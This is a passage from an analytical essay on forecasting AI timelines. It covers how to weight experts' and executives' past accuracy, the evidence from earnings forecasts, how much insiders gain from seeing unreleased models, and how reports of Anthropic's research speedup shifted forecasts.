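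Suppose the forecaster in the worked case updates on the executive's claim, reaches 2031.8, then reads the same claim in another newspaper and updates again. The forecast moves to 2031.3 and its standard deviation falls from 3.1 years to 2.6, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The false confidence may do more harm than the half-year shift, because it makes the forecaster respond too little to new evidence later.

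*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* raises this problem with Morris's rule, which multiplies the decision maker's probabilities by the expert's. The rule gives the decision maker no way to express how much their information overlaps. Ignoring the overlap was part of the rule's appeal, because it spared people from working out a complicated model of what the expert would say, but calibrating the expert properly requires that model. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the literature, also lists information shared by the expert and the decision maker as an unsolved problem.

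The formula can include the overlap as a correlation between the error in the prior and the error in the corrected claim, which have standard deviations of 4 and 5 years in the worked case. With no correlation, the best weight on the claim is 0.39. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.29 and the forecast is 2032.1, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years, barely below the prior's 4. With a correlation of 0.8, the weight is zero. Diebold and colleagues found about that much correlation between economists forecasting growth, so 0.8 isn't an extreme assumption for people who draw on the same public information.

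Forecasters can also count a miss twice. Suppose an executive's claims missed because AI progress slowed for a year. A forecaster who moves the prior later because of the slowdown, and also treats the full delay as the executive's personal bias, has corrected twice for the same slow year. The share of the delay that also surprised other forecasters belongs in the prior, and only the rest is evidence about the executive.

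The cleanest remedy is to build the prior from material that executives had little part in, such as a trend in benchmark scores, and to write it down before reading their claims. A forecaster who can't reconstruct such a prior can calculate the forecast twice, once treating the claim as entirely new and once treating it as already absorbed into the prior. In the worked case, the first calculation gives 2031.8 and the second gives 2033. The assumption about overlap therefore moves the forecast by 1.2 years, four times as much as learning the executive's exact bias would.

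## Whether past accuracy predicts later accuracy

A forecaster who corrects or discounts an executive's dates because of earlier misses assumes that people keep making similar errors. Researchers have tested this assumption on panels of technical experts, entrants in forecasting tournaments, and managers who forecast their companies' earnings. AI executives have too few graded claims for a direct test, so forecasters have to judge how far these results apply to them.

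### Cooke's classical model

The classical model is the best-tested way of weighting experts by their record. The risk researcher Roger Cooke developed it for quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the future melting of ice sheets. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the procedure and tests it.

An analyst asks a panel of experts the questions of interest, along with calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert typically gives three figures: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

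The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least as far from these shares as the actual one. For n questions, the distance is

2n × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals,

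where s is the observed share in an interval and p the expected share. The analyst looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Where the true answers to ten questions fell | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1 below the range, 4 in its lower half, 4 in its upper half, 1 above | 0.83 |
| 2 below, 3 in the lower half, 3 in the upper half, 2 above | 0.10 |
| 3 below, 2 in the lower half, 2 in the upper half, 3 above | 0.002 |
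| All 10 in the upper half | 0.001 |

The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher the more an expert concentrates probability in a narrow range. A range of 2028 to 2030 for an event is more informative than one of 2027 to 2060. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. If the experts in the table's first and second rows have informativeness scores of 0.5 and 1.0, the products are 0.41 and 0.10. The better-calibrated expert gets 80% of the weight despite giving wider ranges. Calibration usually determines the weights, because it typically varies by a factor of 10,000 in a panel of five experts.

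The expert in the table's last row resembles an executive whose events always arrive later than expected. All ten answers fell inside this expert's ranges, and moving all the forecasts in the same direction would improve them, but the expert still scores lowest of the four. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tend to assume that the model adjusts experts' answers, as one would adjust an instrument. The model only weights the answers and never corrects them, so a very low weight doesn't show that an expert's dates are useless.

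### How the weights did on new questions

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions each. Forecasts that weighted experts by their performance on these questions beat a simple average of the experts in all but one study. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the forecasts, which favors weighting.

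For a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of a study's calibration questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted forecasts did better than the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in 1,000 tries if the two methods were equally good. But they typically scored only 1.44 times as high as the simple average on new questions, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

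The remaining gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the simple average, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. Most people planning around an AI date need to know how wrong it could be, so a narrower but somewhat less reliable range may be no better for them.

Other researchers had doubted that the weights worked on new questions. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the forecast for that question. Weighting improved the forecasts in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

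Cooke replies that removing one question biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The two experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert seem four times as credible as the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and it is scored on the tail that was removed. Likewise, removing a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

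This objection is sound, and holding out several questions at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cooke was testing his own model, and he and Colson chose the 80% split, but the result doesn't depend on that choice. Averaged over every size of split, weighting still did better in 23 of 33 studies. Eggstaff and colleagues' earlier analysis of 62 studies also supported weighting. The weighted combination's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the simple average's in 74% of 75 million test predictions, though these reuse the same few hundred questions many times.

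Weighting can also fail badly. In a study called San Diego, with eight experts and ten calibration questions, the weighted forecasts scored less than half as high as the simple average on new questions. Across the 33 studies, the number of calibration questions had no detectable effect on how well weighting worked. Having at least one very well-calibrated expert helped much more. But Colson and Cooke later reported that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate. If no AI executive is well calibrated, giving more weight to the best of them will achieve little.

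### How few claims executives have

Even the smallest of these studies had seven calibration questions for each expert, but Amodei has only three graded claims, Altman has two and Musk has one. Removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, and Colson and Cooke found that weights based on few questions were very unstable.

Ranking executives by their past accuracy would be unreliable. Suppose 80% of one executive's claims come true and 40% of another's, and all the claims are independent. The worse executive would have a 25% chance of matching or beating the better one's record after three claims each, and a 4% chance after ten. Most pairs of executives probably differ by less than 40 percentage points, and their claims are not independent, so the real risk of ranking them wrongly is higher.

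Cooke's method also needs ranges, which executives almost never give. A forecaster could apply it to Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon, but not to Musk's or Altman's claims.

### Scoring people by what they add to a group

Scoring people individually can undervalue someone whose errors differ from everyone else's. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) instead measure how much more accurate the group's average forecast is with each person than without them, and average that difference over past questions. They drop people who make the group less accurate and weight the rest by their contributions.

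Contribution weights beat both a simple average and weights based on each person's own accuracy when 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) argued for the method again, using results from a multiyear geopolitical tournament. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament, contribution weights work best when some members of the crowd have real expertise, from either training or teamwork.

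In an invented example, four outsiders give each milestone in a set of AI milestones a 10% chance, and an executive gives each one 60%. Including the executive raises the group's average from 10% to 20%. Measured by squared error, this improves the group's score on a milestone by 0.17 if it happens and worsens it by 0.03 if it doesn't.

Including the executive therefore improves the group's forecast whenever more than 15% of the milestones happen, but the executive's own score is better than an outsider's only if more than 35% happen. If the true rate is 25%, the executive is the least accurate person in the group and still improves its forecast. A forecaster who looked only at individual accuracy would exclude the executive.

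This is close to the recent situation in AI, where outsiders mostly expected too little progress and executives too much. Including the executive helps only while outsiders remain too cautious. In the example, if the outsiders learn from their misses and move to 25%, including the executive makes the group's forecast worse. Contribution weights therefore need to come from recent questions that both the executive and the outsiders forecast, and there are few of these for AI.

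### What better forecasters do better

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community to study why some people forecast better than others. It divides the sources of error into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the extent to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that later happen than to events that don't. Noise is variation in the probabilities that is unrelated to what happens.

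In their model, each event depends on many signals and happens if the signals add up to more than a threshold. Forecasters pick up some of the relevant signals (information), react to irrelevant ones (noise), and may shift all their readings up or down by a constant amount (bias). The researchers can estimate how much of a group's advantage comes from each part by comparing forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that didn't.

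Noise reduction played a surprisingly consistent role in improving accuracy. *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the paper on the blog Entropic Thoughts, reports that training people in probability reduced noise a little and putting them in teams reduced it a lot. Teams also had better information on short-term questions and less bias on long-term ones. A follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

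These results support the idea that accuracy is a lasting trait, since a person who doesn't react to irrelevant news on one question probably won't on the next. But noise is hard to see in a short record. If an executive predicts one date that turns out to be too early, the cause could be a constant optimism that will affect the next date too, or an unusually exciting month at the company. Telling these apart takes repeated forecasts, preferably of similar events.

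The results may also apply less well to AI timelines than to geopolitics, because much of the error in recent AI forecasts came from a bias that whole groups shared. Colson and Cooke describe selecting superforecasters as giving zero weight to 98% of the project's participants. Yet even superforecasters, with their strong records on other subjects, forecast AI less well than the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A good record in one field is therefore limited evidence of accuracy in another, and an executive's record on code may be weak evidence of their accuracy about general AI.

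### From the next few years to the end of the century

The Persuasion Tournament was designed partly to test whether we can use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions whose answers were known, and compared the ranking with their estimates of long-run risks, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ systematically from the least accurate quarter in their views of long-run risk.

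If the comparison included all 169 participants, a correlation stronger than about 0.15, positive or negative, would usually have been statistically significant. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed, especially because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions.

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, so the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their opinions about the long run. The most accurate participants disagreed about the long run much as everyone else did. If they had agreed, a forecaster would have had some reason to adopt their view. The finding doesn't show that short-run accuracy fails to predict long-run accuracy, but it does mean that forecasters can't use these participants' records to decide which long-run view is right.

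The time spans also differ from those in executive claims. Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, and the questions resolved by mid-2025, up to three years later. The tournament counted three years as the short run, but most executives' current dates are about that far ahead. The tournament therefore doesn't test whether someone who forecasts the next six months well also forecasts the next three years well. Its next questions resolve in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over five to eight.

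Until then, forecasters should be less sure of a correction to a claim about 2029 if they base it on the executive's misses on claims about the next few months. In the worked case, the prior centers on 2033, the corrected claim centers on 2030, and the forecaster knows the executive's bias to within 3 years. Raising that uncertainty to 5 years lowers the claim's weight from 0.39 to 0.28 and moves the forecast from late 2031 to early 2032. The shift is small because the method already allowed for a good deal of error.

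### Managers' earnings forecasts

Managers of listed companies provide a much larger set of insiders' forecasts. They often announce the earnings per share they expect, and the company later reports the actual figure. Outside analysts forecast the same figure, so researchers can compare their forecasts with the managers'. Researchers can also see how investors treat managers with good and bad records.

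Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, cite Williams (1996) as concluding that managers with more accurate records have more influence on stock prices and analysts' opinions. Hutton and Stocken (2021), in *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts*, study the same question for investors. The reputation is partly personal. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* followed individual managers and found that stock prices reacted more strongly to forecasts from those with a history of accuracy.

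*Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) gives the clearest measure of the effect's size, using 23,822 forecasts from 1996 to 2008. It sorts the forecasts into fifths by how far each was above or below what analysts expected. Over the three days around the forecast, stocks with the best news returned about 14 percentage points more than stocks with the worst news. This gap was about 3 points wider for managers with the most accurate records than for those with the least accurate. Investors therefore discounted forecasts from managers with poor records, but only moderately.

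Even this discount seems to have been too large. Over the next three months, prices kept moving in the direction of the managers' forecasts, widening the gap between the stocks with the best and worst news by another 4.6 points on average. This later movement was about 3 points smaller for managers with accurate records. If investors had discounted the less accurate managers' forecasts by the right amount, those managers' stocks should not have kept moving in the forecast direction.

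Ng and colleagues illustrate this with a company that analysts expect to earn 5 cents a share. Its manager forecasts 10 cents, investors partly believe the forecast and raise their estimate to 7, and the company then earns 10. The pattern remained after they controlled for company size, trading costs and several other known causes of slow price movements. It suggests that people with money at stake can give too much weight to a poor record. Ng and colleagues also found that managers with better records made more accurate later forecasts, but they did not publish the figures from that analysis. This is the most direct evidence that accuracy persists, although readers can't tell how strongly without the figures.

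### Errors that stay the same

Hilary and colleagues argue for measuring how consistent a manager's forecast errors are rather than how accurate the forecasts are, because investors can correct for a consistent error. If a manager's forecasts are always 3 cents below actual earnings, and the manager forecasts 48 cents when investors expect 50, investors should raise their estimate to 51.

Investors and analysts seem to make this kind of correction. The study covers 6,813 quarterly forecasts by chief executives from 2002 to 2010. Managers count as consistent if their errors over the previous two years varied less than those of the average analyst forecast, and as accurate if their forecasts were closer than the analysts' more than half the time. The table gives the correlation between the response to a forecast and the news in it, after subtracting the manager's usual error from that news.

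| Manager's record | Correlation with price change | Correlation with analysts' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Inconsistent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Accurate | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Less accurate | 0.28 | 0.36 |

When Hilary and colleagues accounted for consistency and accuracy together, the effect of consistency was roughly two to five times as large as that of accuracy, which was mostly no longer statistically significant. Institutional investors and experienced analysts responded more to consistency, while small investors and inexperienced analysts responded more to accuracy.

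By these measures, managers were more consistent than analysts in 85% of cases but more accurate in only 49%. An insider who knows more than outsiders can still publish a less accurate forecast if it includes a deliberate or habitual error. Anyone who compared only the published forecasts would conclude that managers knew no more than analysts.

Few AI executives have a long or consistent enough record for a similar correction. The stretch factors of Amodei's three graded claims range from about 0.25 to as much as 4, so multiplying the time to his next predicted date by their average would be nearly meaningless. The factors for his two claims about code are closer together. Forecasters may therefore do better to estimate a typical error for each kind of claim, using several speakers' records, than one for each speaker across all kinds of claim. Managers' forecasts don't have this problem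 because they all predict the same quantity.

### What managers know better than analysts

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings. Analysts were more accurate when a company's results moved closely with wider economic factors, such as GDP or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when results depended on their own decisions, which outsiders find hard to anticipate, such as when a company had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or was losing money. The paper found no difference between the two groups at the industry level, even though analysts usually specialize in industries.

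AI executives' claims fit this pattern loosely, though there are very few cases to compare. The two claims that came true, Altman's about a research intern and Amodei's about ASL-3, both concerned the speaker's own company. Amodei's claim about code was wrong for the industry and, by a smaller margin, for Anthropic. Musk's claim about general AI, which depends on every company's progress, was also wrong.

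The industry-level result is the most relevant to general AI. If managers at ordinary companies forecast their industry no better than analysts do, an AI executive's claims about the whole field deserve less extra trust than claims about the company's own work next year. AI may be an exception because a few companies account for most of the progress at the frontier, and one company's next release can change the whole field. In most industries, a single manager has private knowledge of a much smaller share of what will happen.

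### How earnings differ from AI dates

Companies report earnings every quarter under accounting rules, and auditors check the annual figures. Investors therefore learn within months how far off a manager's forecast was, and they rarely have to argue about whether it came true. To judge Amodei's claim about code, they would first have to agree on whose code he meant.

Because companies report earnings frequently, the researchers also had records long enough to use. Hilary and colleagues required at least six quarterly forecasts by the same chief executive over the previous two years. This rule removed 11,245 observations, more than the 6,813 they kept. No AI executive has six graded claims of any kind, so the same rule would exclude them all.

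Managers and AI executives also tend to err in opposite directions. Only about 20% of the managers' forecasts were too high, partly because managers guide analysts toward low numbers that the company can then beat. AI executives have more often promised too much too soon. Forecasters therefore can't use the size of a manager's typical error to estimate an AI executive's, but a consistent error should still be more useful to them than an unpredictable one in both cases.

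A correction also works only while the error stays the same, and managers' errors can change with their interests. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) found that managers bias their forecasts to suit their incentives when the market has difficulty detecting the bias. Investors can check an earnings forecast against reported earnings within a few months. A claim that AI "could" reach some level by 2029 is much harder to check, so executives have more room to make such claims more or less optimistic as their company's needs change.

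## What access to unreleased models adds

Company managers forecast best where results depend on their own decisions. AI executives have a further advantage because they can test models that nobody outside the company has used. How much this access improves a predicted date depends on how far ahead of the public the executives are and how far away the date is.

### What executives can see

The fullest public account of this private information comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of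 a future model's results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, adds internal tests of AI's research ability and a survey of how staff use the models.

Executives also know which experiments failed. Companies seldom describe these failures, so outsiders tend to overrate how smoothly research goes. Outsiders also tend to underrate the best existing models, because they see only the released ones. An executive can correct for both errors. Knowledge of a company's computing plans may stay useful longest, because companies order chips and data centers years ahead.

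Even with all this evidence, the future pace is hard to judge. According to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

### How long the lead lasts

Three cases have dates that outsiders can check, at least roughly.

| Case | When insiders knew | When the public learned | When a comparable model came out |
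|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model reaches the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | Mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | November 2025 |
| Anthropic's model refutes two hypotheses in computer science | Some time before October 2026 | 5 October 2026 | November 2026 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's models improve at almost twice the old rate | August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Does not apply |

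OpenAI's staff knew the Olympiad result only a few days before the public did, since contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, but they had the model to themselves for much longer. Altman said that OpenAI would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a freely downloadable model that also solved five of the six problems. That makes the lead about four months, though DeepSeek's model specialized in mathematics and OpenAI's did not. Google DeepMind shared this lead, having announced the same score two days after OpenAI.

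The October 2026 case concerns two problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM), and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that the standard methods for both were close to the fastest possible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams showed that slightly faster methods exist. They started with a proof from an internal Anthropic model, then simplified and strengthened it. That work took time, so Anthropic must have known about the proof before 5 October, but the exact date isn't public. If Claude Fable 5.2, which was public by November, is as good as the internal model, people outside Anthropic waited a month or two after the announcement for a model that good. If it isn't, the lead is at least two months and still growing.

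The third case is about the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public learned this only when METR published its findings on 5 November, two to three months later. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

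Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a smaller estimate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two internal models in METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, this is about three weeks of progress. But dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, so the comparison leaves out any newer model still in training.

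In these cases, the lead ranged from three weeks to four months, and a forecaster could reasonably assume three months. But the cases come from only two companies and include only announced results. Unannounced results could have longer leads.

### What three months is worth

Even a few weeks of early access can matter for a forecast about the same year. Cotra published the forecast of a 24-hour time horizon on 14 January 2026, about three weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 made it look far too low. Anyone testing that model at Anthropic in mid-January could have seen this before Cotra published. They would have known that the model was much better but not by how much, since the 95% interval Cotra gives for its measured horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours.

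A claim about 2030 depends much more on whether progress keeps its pace. Suppose outsiders' uncertainty about how advanced the best unreleased models are adds an error of three months to their forecasts, and their uncertainty about the pace adds an independent error equal to 30% of the time until the event. An insider who knows exactly how advanced the models are avoids only the first error.

| Time until the event | Outsider's error | Insider who knows the current models | Insider who also knows the pace to within 20% |
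|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months (49% less) | 1.2 months (66% less) |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 3.6 months (23% less) | 2.4 months (49% less) |
| 24 months | 7.8 months | 7.2 months (8% less) | 4.8 months (38% less) |
| 48 months | 14.7 months | 14.4 months (2% less) | 9.6 months (35% less) |

Knowing the current models cuts forecast error by almost half at six months but hardly at all at four years. Executives also see whether new training methods work before any released model uses them. If this gives them a better idea of the pace of progress, as in the last column, they keep about a third of their advantage however distant the date.

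METR's assessment is some evidence that insiders know the pace of progress better than outsiders do. The scores of internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and was otherwise no faster than before. According to Mowshowitz, someone could still argue this from public models alone. However, the internal scores raised the estimated pace only modestly, from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

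The value of such knowledge depends mainly on how long it lasts. A method that works today will probably shape the next model or two, but the methods that matter in 2029 may not exist yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but that finding covers only the next year. If the insider's better view of the pace also covers only the first year, the insider's error at four years is 2.4 months from that year plus 10.8 from the other three. The total is 13.2 months, only about 10% less than an outsider's.

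Executives can also help meet the dates they predict, as OpenAI did with its research intern. This may work well for a named product or an internal milestone. It works less well for general AI in 2030, where extra money helps only if the methods it funds can produce it. A rival could also reach the milestone first, making the date correct without the executive's help.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

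If private knowledge explains executives' early dates, other employees should share their optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

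| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last only those who use AI at work.

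The two groups therefore disagree mostly about the future. They reason alike about AI's effects, since in both groups people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment. But the last row shows that staff already save far more time with AI than other users do, perhaps because much of their work is programming and perhaps because they have better models. Someone who has seen their job change within a year may find further change easier to believe, even if they agree with everyone else about which tasks AI can do.

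A three-month lead is too short to directly explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries. Suppose each group's expected dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. For 39% of adults and 91% of employees to expect the discovery by 2030, the typical employee's date must be about 6.5 years earlier than the typical adult's. With a standard deviation of two years, the difference is still over three years.

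Selection could explain much of it. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to apply to Anthropic, and those who stop expecting it have more reason to leave. Imagined as a simple model, the company would draw its staff at random from US adults, except that people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would be 16 times as likely as others to join and stay. 91% of its staff would then expect one, even if they had learned nothing there. Sixteen is a large ratio, but Anthropic mainly hires people who work with AI, and they were probably more optimistic than most adults before they joined.

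The survey would be more informative if it followed the same people from before they joined, or compared researchers who test unreleased models with staff who never see them. A large gap between those two groups would suggest that access changes people's views. Similar answers would suggest that people who already hold these views are more likely to join, or that opinions spread within the company.

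Optimists can be right regardless of why they are optimistic. The staff answered the survey in August, and in September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the solution is arguably a Nobel-level discovery, and it came more than three years before the date given in the survey.

### What companies now disclose

An executive's private knowledge is worth less once outsiders have it too, and Anthropic has recently published a good deal of such information. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the rise is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

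Forecasters can now extrapolate a number that only insiders had before, but two data points don't determine the shape of the curve. If the share rises in a straight line from 1% in February, it passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. If it follows an S-curve through the same points, it passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% by early February 2027. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year. An executive who has seen the figures for September to November can already tell which curve fits better.

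Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, corrected a different outside estimate in December 2026. He wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the operations used had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on them overestimated how much computing contributed to recent progress, and may have expected a shortage of chips or electricity to slow AI more than it will. Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

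Outside evaluators can disclose what a company would not publish itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

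Evaluators can also warn readers about weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

It will be hard to get AI companies to disclose what would help forecasters most, such as which methods are working and what might stop them, because it would also help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Mowshowitz notes that they included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders now know roughly how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but insiders still know much more about why, and the reasons matter more than the pace when forecasting a date several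 years away.

### How one company's speedup moved a forecast

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update shows how much inside evidence can change outside forecasters' views. The group forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was their largest single reason.

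They began with the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that METR's estimates imply (roughly 2^0.8), then ran several kinds of forecast.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
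| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The main model's date becomes later if its runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May. The methods agree, but their errors are probably correlated, because most of them use figures from Anthropic and staff impressions affect more than one.

Keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate treats a rough number as a fact. A forecaster who starts with a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup, the most that the group's August model allowed, reaches even odds only if METR's findings were 24 times as likely with that speedup as without it. If they were ten times as likely, the chance rises to 29%, which is too low if the model was wrong, as the group now suspects. A forecaster who starts at 20% would reach 71% on the same findings. The size of the update therefore depends on how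 much the forecaster trusted the August model, and the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it felt somewhat more confident than before.

The result is also sensitive to METR's number. With the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models, the same calculation puts the speedup due to AI at only 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. A speedup of that size would be little reason to move a date by more than a year. dprkay suggests that a single jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the scores well. If the jump doesn't happen again, extending a line through it would put the milestone too early.

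The objection that the evidence for the update comes from one company is weaker than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher has to appear at only one company, and Anthropic is among the likeliest. The same evidence would be a poor basis for a forecast about the whole industry.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) contains another check on the estimate. AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms normally contribute half, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress while computing power grows as before. If they contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic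 speedup, or 4 to 9 times, and by perhaps 10 times once the easier ideas have run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

The match is encouraging, but Kaplan's post weakens it a little. If most of the progress comes from algorithms, the multiplier is closer to 2 and the researchers need a speedup closer to 4, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In that case, staff may be overrating how much AI helps them, or the overall speedup may be larger than METR thinks.

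A harder problem is that the evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks. Naam finds that the tasks agents handle in real work at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends. A superhuman researcher would have to be good at choosing what to research, which is closer to that work than to a benchmark. The update is in the right direction, since research at a leading company has clearly sped up, but its dates should have wider ranges than the table suggests.

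Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings should have surprised few people, because insiders had been warning for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines. But in January 2025, nine months before the acceleration that METR measured began, Amodei was already predicting that AI would be better than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027. When an executive gives early dates both before and after a speedup, outsiders can't use those dates to detect it. METR's figures did show the speedup, which is why they led forecasters who had already heard the executives' dates to change their estimates.

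## How incentives shape executives' public dates

Amodei's early dates came before the speedup at Anthropic and may simply reflect optimism. But executives can gain from an early date whether or not they believe it.

### Who gains from an early date

The usual suspicion is that executives give early dates for financial reasons. Marcus complains that Musk's wrong projections err "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction" and that technology reporters rarely ask why. Early dates also help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt quoted by Barfield, said companies have made big investments that "have to pay off".

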